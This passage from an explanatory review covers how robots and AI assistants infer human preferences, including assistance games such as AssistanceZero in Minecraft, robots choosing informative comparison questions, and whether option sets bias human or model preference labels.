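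Milli and Dragan also use a small invented dataset to prove that a more predictive model can lead to worse inferences. In the dataset, three owners allow walking on the grass and six forbid it. Of those who allow it, two walk on the grass and one uses the pavement. Of those who forbid it, two use the pavement and four take the road. Under an accurate model, both kinds of owner are equally likely to use the pavement, so a robot that starts at even odds stays at even odds after seeing an owner there. Under a less accurate model, owners who forbid grass are twice as likely to use the pavement, so the robot infers a 2/3 probability that the owner forbids it. The less accurate model leads to the better inference because two of the three owners on the pavement do forbid grass.

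This works because the robot started with the wrong odds. Twice as many owners forbid grass as allow it, and the second model's error happens to offset the robot's. A robot that started with the right odds would do better with the accurate model. In the tile experiment, each of the eight reward functions came up equally often, as the robot assumed, so wrong starting odds can't explain the result there.

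All the human evidence in this comparison comes from one experiment in which people crossed a small grid. Ho and colleagues' human observers also seemed less affected than the pragmatic robot by wrongly assuming that a demonstrator was trying to communicate. The effect of telling them that a path was meant to communicate did not differ significantly when the demonstrator had only been doing the task. Designers therefore have some reason to start with a literal robot, especially if they don't know who will use it, but the data are too limited to show that pragmatic robots generally do worse.

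### Assistance at a larger scale

Cooperative games of this kind are now usually called "assistance games". For years, researchers could solve only tiny ones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of the building game Minecraft, where it has to help a human build a particular house without knowing what the house looks like. There were more than 10^400 possible houses, while the earlier studies they cite had fewer than 20 possible goals.

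Each correct block earned the pair a point and each incorrect one lost a point. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because an assistant that doesn't yet know the goal usually puts blocks in the wrong place. AssistanceZero instead learns to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated human, it produced these results:

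| | Share of the house completed | Human building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 71% | 200 | none |
| With the standard method | 72% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant learned from corrections too. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

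These results don't show that an assistant has to expect to be taught. Laidlaw and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the human's actions depend on the house and the current state of the building, but not on the history of play from which the assistant learns. The human in their model therefore never chose an action because the assistant had misunderstood something. Players may still have taught the assistant, and a correction can be useful even if the player doesn't intend it as a lesson.

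The training method works in practice but doesn't guarantee the best pair of strategies. According to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), finding that pair is computationally intractable in general, even when both players want the same thing. The paper proposes learning methods for a narrower class of games, called communication games.

### When the machine asks the questions

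In the examples so far, a human has selected what to show the machine. The roles change when a robot shows someone two ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer. The robot is then the presenter, and the person is both a chooser and an observer.

Robots often choose the question with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce their uncertainty on average:

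expected information gain = H(θ) − Σ_q P(q) × H(θ | q)

H(θ) is the robot's uncertainty about the person's preferences before it asks a question, and H(θ | q) is the uncertainty left after answer q. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The robot averages over the possible answers because the answer isn't known in advance.

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) gives the example of a robot learning to put away dishes. It has learned that it should stack them, but not how high to carry them. The most informative question compares a low path with one that stays high throughout. The dishes on the high path never reach the stack, so the person may think the robot is still confused about stacking.

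The robot could avoid this by showing two paths that both stack the dishes and differ only slightly in height. But the person might barely care which one it uses, so the answer would be a poor guide to their preference. A compromise is to compare the low path with one that starts high and comes down to the stack.

Some invented numbers show the trade-off. Suppose the person is equally likely to prefer low or high paths and answers by the softmax rule with a consistency parameter of 1. Leave aside any effect of stacking on the answer, and let the difference in height be worth 2, 1.5 or 0.5 to the person:

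| Second path, compared with a low path that stacks the dishes | Value of the height difference | Expected information gain | What the person may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays high and doesn't stack | 2 | 0.47 bits | The robot is unsure about height and stacking |
| Starts high, then stacks | 1.5 | 0.31 bits | The robot is unsure only about height |
| Slightly higher, and stacks | 0.5 | 0.04 bits | The robot is unsure only about height |

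To choose questions that reveal its progress, the robot needs a model of how people interpret them. Habibian and colleagues summarise what the robot has learned as the average features of the behaviour it would now choose, and how much those features vary under its current beliefs. In the dishes example, the variation would be zero for stacking and larger for height. The model predicts that people will think the robot is unsure about features that differ between the options and has learned the features that stay the same.

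In the newspaper example, a reader could take a contrast between plans as a sign that a feature was relevant, but here a contrast is a sign of the robot's uncertainty.

Habibian and colleagues tested their approach in simulations, an online survey and user studies with a real robot. Questions chosen only to inform the robot were no better than random ones at showing people its progress, and questions chosen only to reveal that progress were no better than random ones at teaching the robot people's preferences. A robot that balanced the two aims learned as quickly as robots using existing methods and also kept people informed.

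A misleading question might also distort the answer. Someone who prefers high paths but thinks the robot has forgotten about stacking could choose the low path to correct it. A robot that took this choice as a preference about height would wrongly conclude that the person prefers low paths. This is the same mistake as taking a human teacher's choices literally, but here the robot's own question would have prompted the teaching.

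People in these studies inferred what the robot had learned, but they already knew it was trying to learn their preferences. The results therefore don't show that people infer a machine's goals from the options it offers.

### Do the options change raters' labels?

People who compare chatbot answers for training also choose from options that someone or something else selected. If a third answer changes which of the other two they prefer, as in the attraction effect, their labels will partly reflect the set. Suppose raters pick answers A and B equally often, but favour B over A by 60 to 40 once a weaker version of B is added. Engineers who fit a reward function with the softmax rule and a consistency parameter of 1 would then score B 0.41 higher than A.

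A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study of whether such context effects occur in human preference labels. The closest work, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), reports a preregistered test of a model called Jev, which had to choose the right label for pieces of text. Adding an unrelated or somewhat similar label changed its top choice in 5–6% of cases, and adding a near copy of an existing label changed it in 15%. When the choice was already contested, the rates were 14–16% and 31%.

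The changes went in the opposite direction to the attraction effect. Adding a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which raised the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 10%. This is closer to the example of painting half the buses blue, where near copies compete mainly with each other. The pattern remained when the researchers gave the options neutral names and moved the original wording into their descriptions. But Jev's task was to find a correct answer, so its errors are weak evidence about how people choose between answers they like.

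Many comparisons show raters only two answers, so no third answer can influence them. Raters could still infer something from the pair about the system that produced it. A rater who sees two very cautious answers might conclude that the developer wants caution, and then reward the more cautious one. The same search found no study of whether raters draw such inferences. Researchers could test this by showing all raters the same pairs, but telling some that the system picked the pairs to settle a particular uncertainty and others that it drew them at random.
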